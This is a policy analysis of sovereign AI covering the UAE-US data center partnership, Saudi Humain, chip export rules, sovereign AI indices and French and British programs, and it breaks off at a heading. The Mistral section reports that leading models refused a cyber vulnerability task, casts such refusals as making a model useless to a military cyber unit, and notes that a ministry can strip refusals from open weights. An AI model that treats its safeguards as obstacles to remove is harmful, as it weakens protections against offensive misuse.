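The Emirati and American governments announced their AI partnership in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The plan, set out in the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, starts with a one-gigawatt data center and grows into a five-gigawatt campus. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president.

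G42 is building the campus, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers and sell American-managed cloud services across the region (US Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). According to the same announcement, the compute is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners (G42, 2025). OpenAI and Oracle are to run it.

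The United States might allow the Emirates to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Press reports at the time described a draft that set aside a fifth of the chips for G42 and the rest for American companies.

In return, the Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE," according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). They also promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* reports that the Emirati fund MGX has since taken part in the purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American company valued at about $40 billion.

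The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 had already promised to stop buying Chinese equipment and to divest from Huawei. That promise cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and for Microsoft's Brad Smith to join G42's board, according to Hawkins' *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*.

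### Who may receive chips in the Emirates

The Commerce Department approved Microsoft and Oracle projects in the Emirates before it granted approval to any Emirati company. On November 19, 2025, it authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements." Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 35,000 GB300s match about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times what the 2025 Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country in its middle group over three years.

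The rule of July 10, 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. However, BIS kept a separate license requirement for AI chips going to the Emirates and exempted only these recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify.
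- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027. By then they must "become U.S. companies" or apply again.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

Unless the November 2026 rule changed this, any other Emirati company still needs a license. To keep its exemption, G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, may have to become a US company, which is an odd condition for a sovereign AI program. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the July rule does not define what becoming a US company would mean.

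The favorable treatment is also specific to the Emirates. BIS cited the country's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which began in February 2026. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only country in the group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, and that Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and cited reported concerns that technology could reach China.

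### What was running in the Emirates by December 2026

The first advanced Nvidia chips had reached the Emirates by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. On December 8, G42's data center company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts. The buildings were just entering commissioning, the testing stage before regular use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Their capacity is 4 percent of the total planned for the campus and less than half of the 500 megawatts that the embassy had expected to come online in 2026.

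The UAE had AI compute outside the campus, including Oracle's cloud in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025, G42 said it was running three of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, at least two of them in the region. Emirati engineers therefore have some experience of operating large clusters themselves, although American companies are to operate the campus.

### Humain and Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia works mainly through Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain has more control over its data centers than G42 has over the Abu Dhabi campus, because it sells computing services under its own name. It also depends more on individual American licenses, since Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the Emirates' exemptions. Hawkins reports that Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

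Humain's plans are much larger than what it has running. In November 2025 it said it would acquire up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years for sites in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Business Recorder reported that it also agreed with Elon Musk's xAI to develop a 500-megawatt data center in the kingdom. By September 2026, a system with MI355X chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, was serving customers, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add up to 250 megawatts, but not before the second half of 2027.

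Humain's latest agreement with Nvidia covers 84 megawatts. Deployment of about 6,000 chips is due to start in the last quarter of 2026, followed by about 21,000 newer ones in mid-2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer is to get 50 of the 84 megawatts. About 60% of the new capacity would therefore be in Saudi Arabia but unavailable to Saudi users.

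Two Saudi state loans from November 2026 also show how far planned power capacity exceeds the chips being financed. One, of up to $293 million, pays for chips that draw about 25 megawatts. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for grid connections that could supply a gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets this as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. A simpler explanation may be that Saudi Arabia needs an American license for the chips but not for substations.

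The table compares five projects. A data center in the Gulf can have an American operator, American users or both.

| Project | Location | Owner or builder | Operator | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW (in commissioning) | Abu Dhabi | G42 builds it | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI and its customers |
| Amazon's cloud (damaged in 2026) | UAE | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon's customers |
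| AMD system (running) | Saudi Arabia | Humain's joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Humain | Humain's customers |
| Nvidia expansion, 50 MW (planned for 2027) | Saudi Arabia | Humain | Not announced | An American company |
| Nvidia expansion, 34 MW (from late 2026) | Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | Mostly Humain's cloud customers |

### If the host seized the building

Suppose Abu Dhabi plans a military operation that Washington opposes, and OpenAI cuts off the Emirati government. Soldiers then enter a data center on the campus and escort the American staff out. Suppose also that the building contains 35,000 GB300 chips, the number the United States authorized G42 to buy in 2025.

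A government that seized the site would immediately hold the chips, servers and network equipment, and its own grid would supply the electricity. It might also hold the weights of a closed model, but it could not count on being able to use them. Operators can encrypt stored weights and keep the keys elsewhere, and recent Nvidia chips can protect data even during processing. The American operator could also delete the weights or withdraw the keys when the soldiers arrived. Cutting the power would erase whatever remained in the chips' working memory.

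The government would not have the administrator accounts. Its engineers could try to wipe the machines and install their own software, which would probably take days or weeks, and longer if the operator had locked the firmware. The American suppliers would stop providing updates, technical support and spare parts. The government would also have to replace the departed staff, although G42's experience with its own supercomputers would help.

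If the engineers succeeded, they could run an open-weight model. The chips would have enough memory for nearly 2,000 copies of Kimi K3, assuming the same memory per copy as in the earlier example of Poland. At 40 percent of their peak speed, the chips could also perform 10²⁶ training operations in about a month. Seizing the building would give the Emirates a great deal of compute, but probably not OpenAI's model.

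The published security terms suggest that Washington would notice at once. G42 is piloting a "Common Operating Picture," which tracks every workload cryptographically and checks that only authorized parties use the chips. The embassy says it gives American partners a real-time view of US-made chips in the Emirates. The soldiers could disconnect it, but the loss of signal would be a warning. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has called the framework voluntary. The public descriptions include monitoring but not remote disabling, but the full license conditions are secret, and the people who described the approvals to Hawkins declined to give details of them.

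A seizure of the campus would put other Emirati property at risk. Washington could freeze the US data centers that the Emirates financed under the matching pledge, along with other Emirati investments, which BIS values at more than a trillion dollars. It could also remove Emirati agencies and companies from the list of approved chip recipients. The matching pledge thus gives the United States collateral for the campus, whether or not anyone intended it to.

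In *Global Compute and National Security*, CNAS researcher Egan (2025) warns that without adequate safeguards, nondemocratic countries with cheap energy and few regulatory obstacles could build more AI compute than the United States. Egan supports the Gulf partnerships but wants the most capable clusters to stay under American control while partners get somewhat less advanced compute. The New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* addresses the risk of chips leaking to American adversaries and proposes regulatory responses that depend on when and how often this happens.

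Diversion is more likely than seizure because a government could hope to keep it secret. Seizure makes sense only if the host values the immediate operation more than its whole relationship with Washington. Even then, the Emirates would have a less risky option, since their defense ministry can now import chips without a license and install them in its own buildings before any dispute begins.

### Iranian attacks on Gulf data centers

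Iran responded to the American and Israeli strikes of 2026 by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has also come under attack.

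Hosting data centers can therefore make access less secure. Customers in the Emirates and Bahrain lost services even though Amazon wanted to provide them. A ministry renting a model that ran in Virginia would have kept its access as long as its connection abroad worked. A host also takes on some of its supplier's enemies, particularly if it puts American data centers next to an American base.

Officials have since begun to revise the campus plan. According to Reuters' sources, the later phases will probably be spread across the country instead of occupying one site. Officials are considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also includes interceptors against drones and missiles. G42 says the project is going as planned and that the company continuously reviews the details.

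Dispersing the data centers would reduce the damage from any one strike, but defending them better may create a new dependence on the United States. The Emirates' existing missile defenses include the American Patriot and THAAD systems, which need American interceptors and support. If the country relies on these systems to protect its data centers, a dispute with the United States could affect both the chips and their defenses.

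### Military use, Falcon and ALLaM

No public evidence confirms that the campus, Humain's data centers or either country's national language models serve the armed forces. This is only a weak sign that they do not, because armed forces often keep such systems secret. The July rule allows the Emirati military to receive chips without a license, but that does not mean it has bought any. The possible mountain sites for military data suggest that officials expect the armed forces to use data centers of this kind, but do not indicate which models the armed forces would run.

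The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, developed Falcon and published its weights, so the Emirati armed forces could run it on their own chips without anyone's permission. Its development was less independent, because the institute trained the 180-billion-parameter version from 2023 on as many as 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud.

The Saudi Data and AI Authority developed ALLaM, a family of Arabic and English models, and Humain offers a version as a chat service. The authority built several early versions by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. ALLaM can still be operationally independent, even though its developers needed a foreign model to make it.

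For military work, both countries could use a stronger foreign open-weight model instead. The Emirati defense ministry is better placed to do so because it can buy its own chips under the July rule. It cannot give them to a contractor that is not on the approved list of end users, and a state-owned arms company would need its own license or approval. If the ministry used OpenAI's models at Stargate UAE, it would still depend on a rented service, though one hosted in the country.

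### Leverage or dependence

The Gulf states may have leverage because American companies are short of electricity and capital, and the Gulf can supply both. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, has said he does not know how to win the AI race without such partners. Cisco sells equipment to these projects, so he has an interest in making that argument, but the terms for the Emirates did improve quickly. The Biden administration limited the country's access to chips because of its ties to China. By July 2026, the Emirati government and the country's leading AI company could import them without a license.

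The Emirates' leverage in gaining the last of these improvements in chip access seems to have come from its usefulness in a war, and hosting data centers was probably not the main reason. BIS explained the improvement largely by pointing to military cooperation, trade and investment, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes it as a reward for wartime help. Saudi Arabia also hosts American AI companies but has not received the same treatment.

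The data centers could give the Emirates more leverage later. OpenAI could lose a 200-megawatt campus without much harm to its global business, since its site in Abilene, Texas, is to have 1.2 gigawatts. A threat to cut the power would be serious if the campus reached five gigawatts. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, notes that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of current Emirati demand. A shutdown would also hurt the Emirates, because it would leave an enormous investment idle and might interrupt the government's own AI services.

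The case that the Gulf states depend on the United States rests on who operates the systems and who can replace them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that smaller states can realistically control how they run models and govern their data. Under the Abu Dhabi arrangement, however, American companies would control much of how the models are run. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has said of American technology, "We are not hedging." That may reassure American officials, but it weakens any threat to turn to China.

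Both views can be right, because the Emirates can stop American companies from using the campus far more easily than it can make the campus run an American model for its own army. Its leverage may help it negotiate better terms over the years, but in a military crisis it would have to rely on chips that its own staff already operated. Under the current terms, G42's exemption expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it.

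## What sovereign AI programs contain, measured across countries

Oracle, an American company, runs the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, a $3.54 billion project, for Abu Dhabi's government. Whether such a cloud is sovereign depends on the definition, so researchers who compare national programs have to choose one before they can count what the programs contain.

### Definitions of sovereign AI

AI sovereignty grew out of older claims to control over computing. China's "cyber sovereignty," set out in a 2010 white paper, means state control over the information that reaches people in the country. According to *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), Europe's "digital sovereignty" is broader and includes setting rules for the digital economy, as the EU did with its data protection law. Data sovereignty is narrower and concerns where data sits and whose law applies to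 it, so a state can have complete sovereignty over its data and still rent every model that processes it. Cloud sovereignty also covers who operates the servers. The paper describes AI sovereignty as a shift toward managing dependencies, from minerals and chips to models and applications.

Definitions of sovereign AI differ on how much of a country's AI has to be domestic. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes the World Economic Forum's definition, which is to "reduce reliance on foreign AI technologies by developing domestic AI capabilities," and IBM's, which is the capacity to control one's AI technology, wherever it comes from. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told governments in February 2026 that they could buy American technology and have sovereign AI "within your borders, under your control" (Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI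 sovereignty*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) prefers to speak of agency, the capacity for "autonomous choice within a state of interdependence."

A program can meet one of these definitions and fail another. The Emirati model K2-Think, released in September 2025, is built on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Emirates can run and modify K2-Think, which satisfies IBM's definition, but they relied on a foreign developer's model to build it. Malaysia hosts data centers of both Amazon and Alibaba so that it can switch between them. Huynh (2026) points out in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that this also exposes infrastructure in Malaysia to American and Chinese law. By contrast, the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would keep foreign cloud companies away from sensitive work.

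IBM's definition is the closest to independence of operation, though control in ordinary times does not guarantee control during a dispute with the supplier.

### How CNAS decides what to count

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the broadest published count of sovereign AI projects. Its method memo sets three criteria for inclusion. The government must back the project with both a formal document, such as a law or contract, and a material contribution, such as money, land or computing time. The project must explicitly aim to strengthen domestic AI for the sake of security, the economy, or culture and language. It must also build AI infrastructure, train or adapt a model, or assemble data for AI.

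CNAS set low financial thresholds to avoid excluding poorer countries. Where the budget is public, the government has to contribute at least $2 million to an infrastructure project, or $250,000 to a model or data project. Large clusters cost roughly $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, $2 million buys 40 to 65 chips, enough to run about one copy of Kimi K3.

CNAS counts infrastructure only if it is in the country, or in the region for a shared program, but a foreign company may operate it, so the Oracle cloud in Abu Dhabi counts. CNAS excludes ready-made AI services that a government buys for routine use, and it leaves out the United States and China entirely. It counts a formally announced project the same as a working one, even though Stanford FSI reports that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

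Published totals for the index differ because its editions use data from different dates. The first edition, published in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions as of January, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by the index's co-author Pablo Chavez. The August edition lists 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union as of June. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) says 41 of them were new in the first half of 2026. The rest of the increase presumably comes from older projects that the researchers added later.

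Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the 184 projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. Infrastructure's share of new projects was 80 percent of 41, up from 62 percent in the previous six months. Governments are putting more of their effort into compute, where American suppliers are hardest to avoid.

### Foreign partners, base models and spending

CNAS finds that more than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involve an American company. About half of all the projects therefore have a disclosed American partner. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

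The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between the two editions, which probably overstates any growth in independence. The index entry for A.X K1, a South Korean model, lists only Korean partners, although SK Telecom trained it on as many as 1,536 Nvidia chips. The entry for 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish computing center, lists only Spanish and European partners and does not specify the chips. CNAS itself finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology.

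Many model projects start from weights that a foreign company has published. Of the 25 projects that disclose a base model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. Chinese base models were rare before 2025, but by mid-2026 CNAS found them in six countries. Companies may release fewer new models with open weights. Consensus Drift reports that Meta's AI chief has said the company's Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has signaled a more closed approach.

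Some governments train models from scratch because they worry about losing access to foreign ones. CNAS counts 21 such projects, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. All of these models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Of the 50 model projects in the first edition, 43 had released their weights in some open form or planned to, so a national model rarely gives a government a capability that other states cannot download.

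Spending is much more concentrated than the number of projects suggests. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, and 40 percent of the countries have only one project. These sums include money that governments have only said they intend to spend, so they measure governments' ambitions better than their actual capacity.

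Project counts are an even weaker guide to capacity. Adastra2, an addition to a French supercomputer, and the Abu Dhabi cloud each count as one project, but Adastra2 has 112 AMD chips and the Abu Dhabi cloud has more than 4,000 from Nvidia.

### What American companies sell as sovereignty

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a 2026 Stanford study by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, examines what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI. It concludes that the products give customers more control over infrastructure, data and local use, but often move the dependence elsewhere instead of ending it.

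| Offering | Who operates it | What the customer gains | What the supplier keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia "AI factory" | Often a domestic telecom company | Chips and data under local operation | Chip designs, software and future deliveries |
| Public cloud with "sovereignty controls" | The American cloud company | Local data processing, sometimes its own encryption keys | Ownership and operation |
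| Partner-operated cloud | A local company | Local administrators and some protection from foreign data requests | The underlying cloud technology |
| Isolated cloud | Local staff with security clearance | Service that can continue without a connection | Updates and new versions |
| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI and its partners | Access adapted to local languages and needs | The model and its weights |

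By June 2026, Nvidia had led or supported AI factories in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue. A buyer may own and run the whole installation, but switching to another chipmaker would mean rewriting a lot of code. The buyer may also need an American license, as Kazakhstan found when export controls delayed its first supercomputer.

OpenAI makes a more limited offer. The company had 18 country partnerships by June, about half of them tied to Stargate, its data center program. OpenAI says it is not trying to help countries own their models, and its customers cannot inspect or change the underlying systems. The company can also change its plans, as it did when it shelved Stargate UK.

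The cloud companies' products vary more widely in the protection they offer. Some let customers keep their encryption keys outside the cloud, so that the company cannot read stored data. But Amazon, like Microsoft, has promised to contest in court any order to suspend its European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an admission that technical controls do not remove American jurisdiction. A local operator offers more protection. In France, for example, a company controlled by the defense and technology group Thales runs a cloud built on Google's technology. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has EU-resident staff, but its legal protection is weaker because Amazon wholly owns it.

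A local operator mainly limits what the supplier can see. An isolated cloud also makes it harder for the supplier to stop the service or forbid particular uses, although the study cites doubts about how isolated some of these systems are. All of the offerings still require renewal.

Buying from a smaller local company does not avoid foreign dependencies either. All the companies the researchers reviewed outside the big five had notable ones. Sovereign Australia AI, for instance, relies on Nvidia chips. For these sellers, "sovereign" mostly describes where a system runs and whose law governs it.

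The study relies on public information, much of it from the companies themselves, so it cannot show what the contracts allow a supplier to do. Stanford's institute also receives money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, though this funding is unlikely to explain findings so critical of those companies' marketing.

### Company headquarters and local production

Liu and Turobov, of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, compare 47 countries and territories across the whole supply chain, not just government projects. A country holds a "position" in one of the chain's 137 elements if a company headquartered there supplies it or if it is produced there.

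In a dispute, a government can give orders to a company headquartered in its country, but it can seize only the factories and other assets on its own soil.

Liu and Turobov count a country's companies that supply the same element as one position, so a country that dominates world production of an element scores the same for it as a country that makes a little. The United States and China hold multiple positions in most or all of the 14 layers. Japan is present in many layers but has fewer elements in each, and many countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia appear in only one or two layers.

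The researchers also analyzed 117 policy documents to see which elements governments write about. About a third of all references concern four of the 137 elements: public subsidies and investment, standards and governance bodies, rules on hosting and data, and national or specialized datasets. About a third of the elements are never mentioned. The policies tend to overlook materials, packaging processes and networking hardware, which a country can run short of if suppliers cut it off, even if it has good datasets.

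### Military use and survival after a cut-off

None of these studies measures how much AI a country's armed forces can use. National security is one of the aims that can qualify a project for the CNAS index, but the index has no field for military users. CNAS mentions a French defense AI program and a Ukrainian defense data platform. The index omits secret systems and ready-made services that a defense ministry rents. It can therefore include a language model meant for schools and leave out the most capable model that the same country's army uses.

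The studies also don't establish what would keep working if a supplier withdrew. That depends on who holds the administrator accounts, whether local staff can run the system alone, where the weights are stored and how many spare chips there are. The CNAS index records location, hardware, partners and licensing, which allow only a rough guess.

*Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) rates 12 countries and blocs separately on autonomy, meaning control over AI capabilities, and resilience, meaning the ability to sustain them through shocks. A forecaster cannot tell from a national rating whether a particular ministry's system would keep working if a particular supplier cut off access.

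### The case for partial control

Many researchers who reject full self-sufficiency still think some control is worth paying for. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible. Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence," in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, uses several suppliers and makes sure it can move its systems between them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC fund Brookings, one of the two institutes behind Tanner and colleagues' report, and would benefit if governments kept buying from abroad. The advice is still sensible, because even the United States doesn't make everything it needs.

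García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue in *Programmable Sovereignty* that states should govern AI mainly through rules and standards, backed by a deliberately small amount of hardware, above all pooled compute. They think this is enough to make a state's commitments credible and its dependence reversible. Even with good laws, a government with no compute of its own cannot easily leave a supplier.

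A weaker domestic model can also be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

The main objection to spending on sovereign AI is that it may buy little lasting control. Tanner and colleagues warn of duplicated and underused investments. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) argues that British spending on infrastructure and partnerships will bring "temporary access to technology rather than lasting capacity" unless there is also demand for British products. Otherwise, public services default to established technology companies, and domestic companies struggle to find the customers they need to grow.

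For military purposes, the value of partial control depends on whether the parts a state controls form a working system. A ministry that owns its data and chips but rents its model has nothing to run if the supplier cuts off access, unless it has stored an open-weight model. Because such models are free to download, compute is often the missing part, which supports García-Herrero and Dutta's emphasis on it. Sharing a computing cluster with other states is riskier in war than in peacetime, because a state that wants to fight may need the consent of the state where the chips are.

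## National programs in France and the United Kingdom

France and Britain are beginning to differ in AI as they already do in nuclear weapons. France builds its own nuclear missiles, while Britain gets its Trident missiles from an American manufacturer. In AI, France has a domestic developer of large models and an agreement to use them throughout its armed forces. Britain has spent mainly on computers and start-ups, and its most famous AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London but belongs to an American company.

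### Mistral's models and the frontier

The Paris company Mistral AI released a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on October 6, 2026. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), it published the weights on October 29. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. Mistral trained it from scratch, without a foreign base model.

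Large 4 is well behind the best American models. On FrontierCode 2.0, an October 2026 benchmark that grades whether a software project's maintainer would accept an AI's changes, Mistral reports 19.7 percent for Large 4, while Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The gap is similar on the Intelligence Index, a broader measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Large 4 scores 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58, according to *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) from Le Fil IA, an automated French news service.

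Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that the preview of Mistral's Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China but scored below open models from four Chinese companies. After three more weeks of training, Large 4 narrowly led the open-weight models in Mistral's FrontierCode comparison.

Its results are better in cybersecurity, the field where armed forces have the most obvious use for such a model. Large 4 scores 51 percent on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, while the best Chinese open model in Mistral's comparison scores 57 percent. In one of the index's tests, a model must reproduce a real vulnerability and then repair it. Mistral says that Large 4 scored highest of any model on this test, and that several leading American models scored near zero because they refused the task. A stronger model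 would be of no use to a military cyber unit if it refused the unit's requests.

Mistral's Large 4 refuses about 97 percent of malicious cyber requests, according to the company's measurements. But during the preview, Mistral gave state authorities and selected partners access with fewer restrictions. A ministry that has the weights can also remove the refusals without Mistral's help.

### Chips, data centers and shareholders

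Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers. The chips come from Taiwan but fall under US export rules. For now, a French company can buy them without a license unless it plans to rent significant computing power to Chinese companies.

In March 2026 the company announced that it had borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips for a data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Some of these chips may have been used to train Large 4.

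France also has a supercomputer manufacturer, Bull, but it too needs American chips. According to *Supercalculateurs* (Rahmoune, 2026), Bull won a €388 million contract for a machine in Finland, due in 2027, that will use AMD accelerators.

Some of Mistral's funding is also foreign. It raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, with South Korea's Samsung among the investors, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). A year earlier, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11 percent of Mistral. Nvidia and several American venture capital firms also own shares.

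These shareholders cannot take back a model that the French armed forces already have. They might influence later decisions, such as whether Mistral keeps publishing its model weights or sells itself to a larger company, although French law lets the government block foreign takeovers in sensitive industries. Nvidia has more power over Mistral as its chip supplier than as a minority shareholder.

### What the European Union adds

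France cannot match American spending on compute, so it is also relying on the European Union. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories," each with about 100,000 advanced chips. These are still plans, and if they go ahead, most of the chips will probably be American, because no European company makes a comparable product. The sites would also serve researchers and companies from many countries, so one country's army could not rely on them as a reserve.

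The Commission followed this in 2026 with a European Technological Sovereignty Package. RUSI reports that the package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would expand the infrastructure for frontier AI, and an open-source strategy meant to develop European AI tools. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the act before it can take effect. RUSI doubts that the push for sovereignty will produce real independence.

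### What the French armed forces run

In May 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces set up an AI agency, AMIAD, with a budget of €300 million, according to ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI*. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told the ministry that sovereignty requires "people who also know how to develop" the technology. The agency planned to employ 300 people by 2026, three-quarters of them in technical jobs.

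AMIAD and Mistral signed a first agreement in March 2025. A three-year framework agreement followed on December 16, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The agreement makes Mistral's models, software and services available to the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) reports that the software is to run on French infrastructure.

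The French defense ministry has its own classified supercomputer, Asgard. *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (Ruitenberg, 2024) described the plan for it. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and France's Orange won the contract. Asgard's AI chips are probably American too, since Hewlett Packard Enterprise builds its large AI computers around Nvidia and AMD chips.

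*Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) reports that Mistral's models help the armed forces draft arms contracts and plan naval missions, and that they have a role in Pendragon, an experimental robot unit. Mistral (2026) describes joint research on robotics and embedded systems, in which a model runs on the machine itself and needs no connection to a data center.

Adding AI to existing weapons may be harder. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 France's arms procurement agency was reviewing its contract clauses to require open architectures, so that the forces could add AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. The review suggests that current contractors do not already make such additions easy.

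France does well on three of the four questions about a supplier. Neither Mistral nor the US government has a known way to stop a model that runs on the ministry's own computers. Mistral probably cannot see how the forces use a model on a classified network. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says the company chooses its customers but guarantees them "total sovereignty over weapons operation," according to an AFP report carried by Space War. A ministry with its own copy of the model does not need to rely on that promise.

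France's weak point is renewing its AI capability. Mistral can keep improving its models on the chips it has, but it needs more American chips to keep up with frontier models.

### British computers and American data centers

The British government's Sovereign AI unit has £500 million to invest in AI companies and support them with public computing time. In November 2026 it backed the chip designer Fractile (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026) and the autonomous defense company Agon (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, 2026). If Fractile succeeds, Britain will have an AI chip of its own design, but a foundry, probably in Taiwan, will still have to make it.

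Britain's largest public AI computer is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and fully opened in July 2025. A £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh is to follow as part of a £1.1 billion hardware plan, according to *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026). The October 2026 Budget provided £700 million for AI and promised important data centers priority access to the electricity grid, according to *UK Budget 2026* (Chapman, 2026). Some of this money may already have been announced.

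Foreign companies are financing much larger projects. In September 2025, during a state visit by President Trump, Microsoft said it would work with the British company Nscale on a site in Loughton, near London, with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips. OpenAI announced Stargate UK the same week and later shelved it. In June 2026, AMD and the Dutch-based cloud company Nebius promised to invest nearly £4 billion, Blackman reports. If these projects are built, Britain will host far more compute, but foreign companies will operate most of it. Those companies can also cancel whatever they have not yet built.

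### Lumen Sovereign

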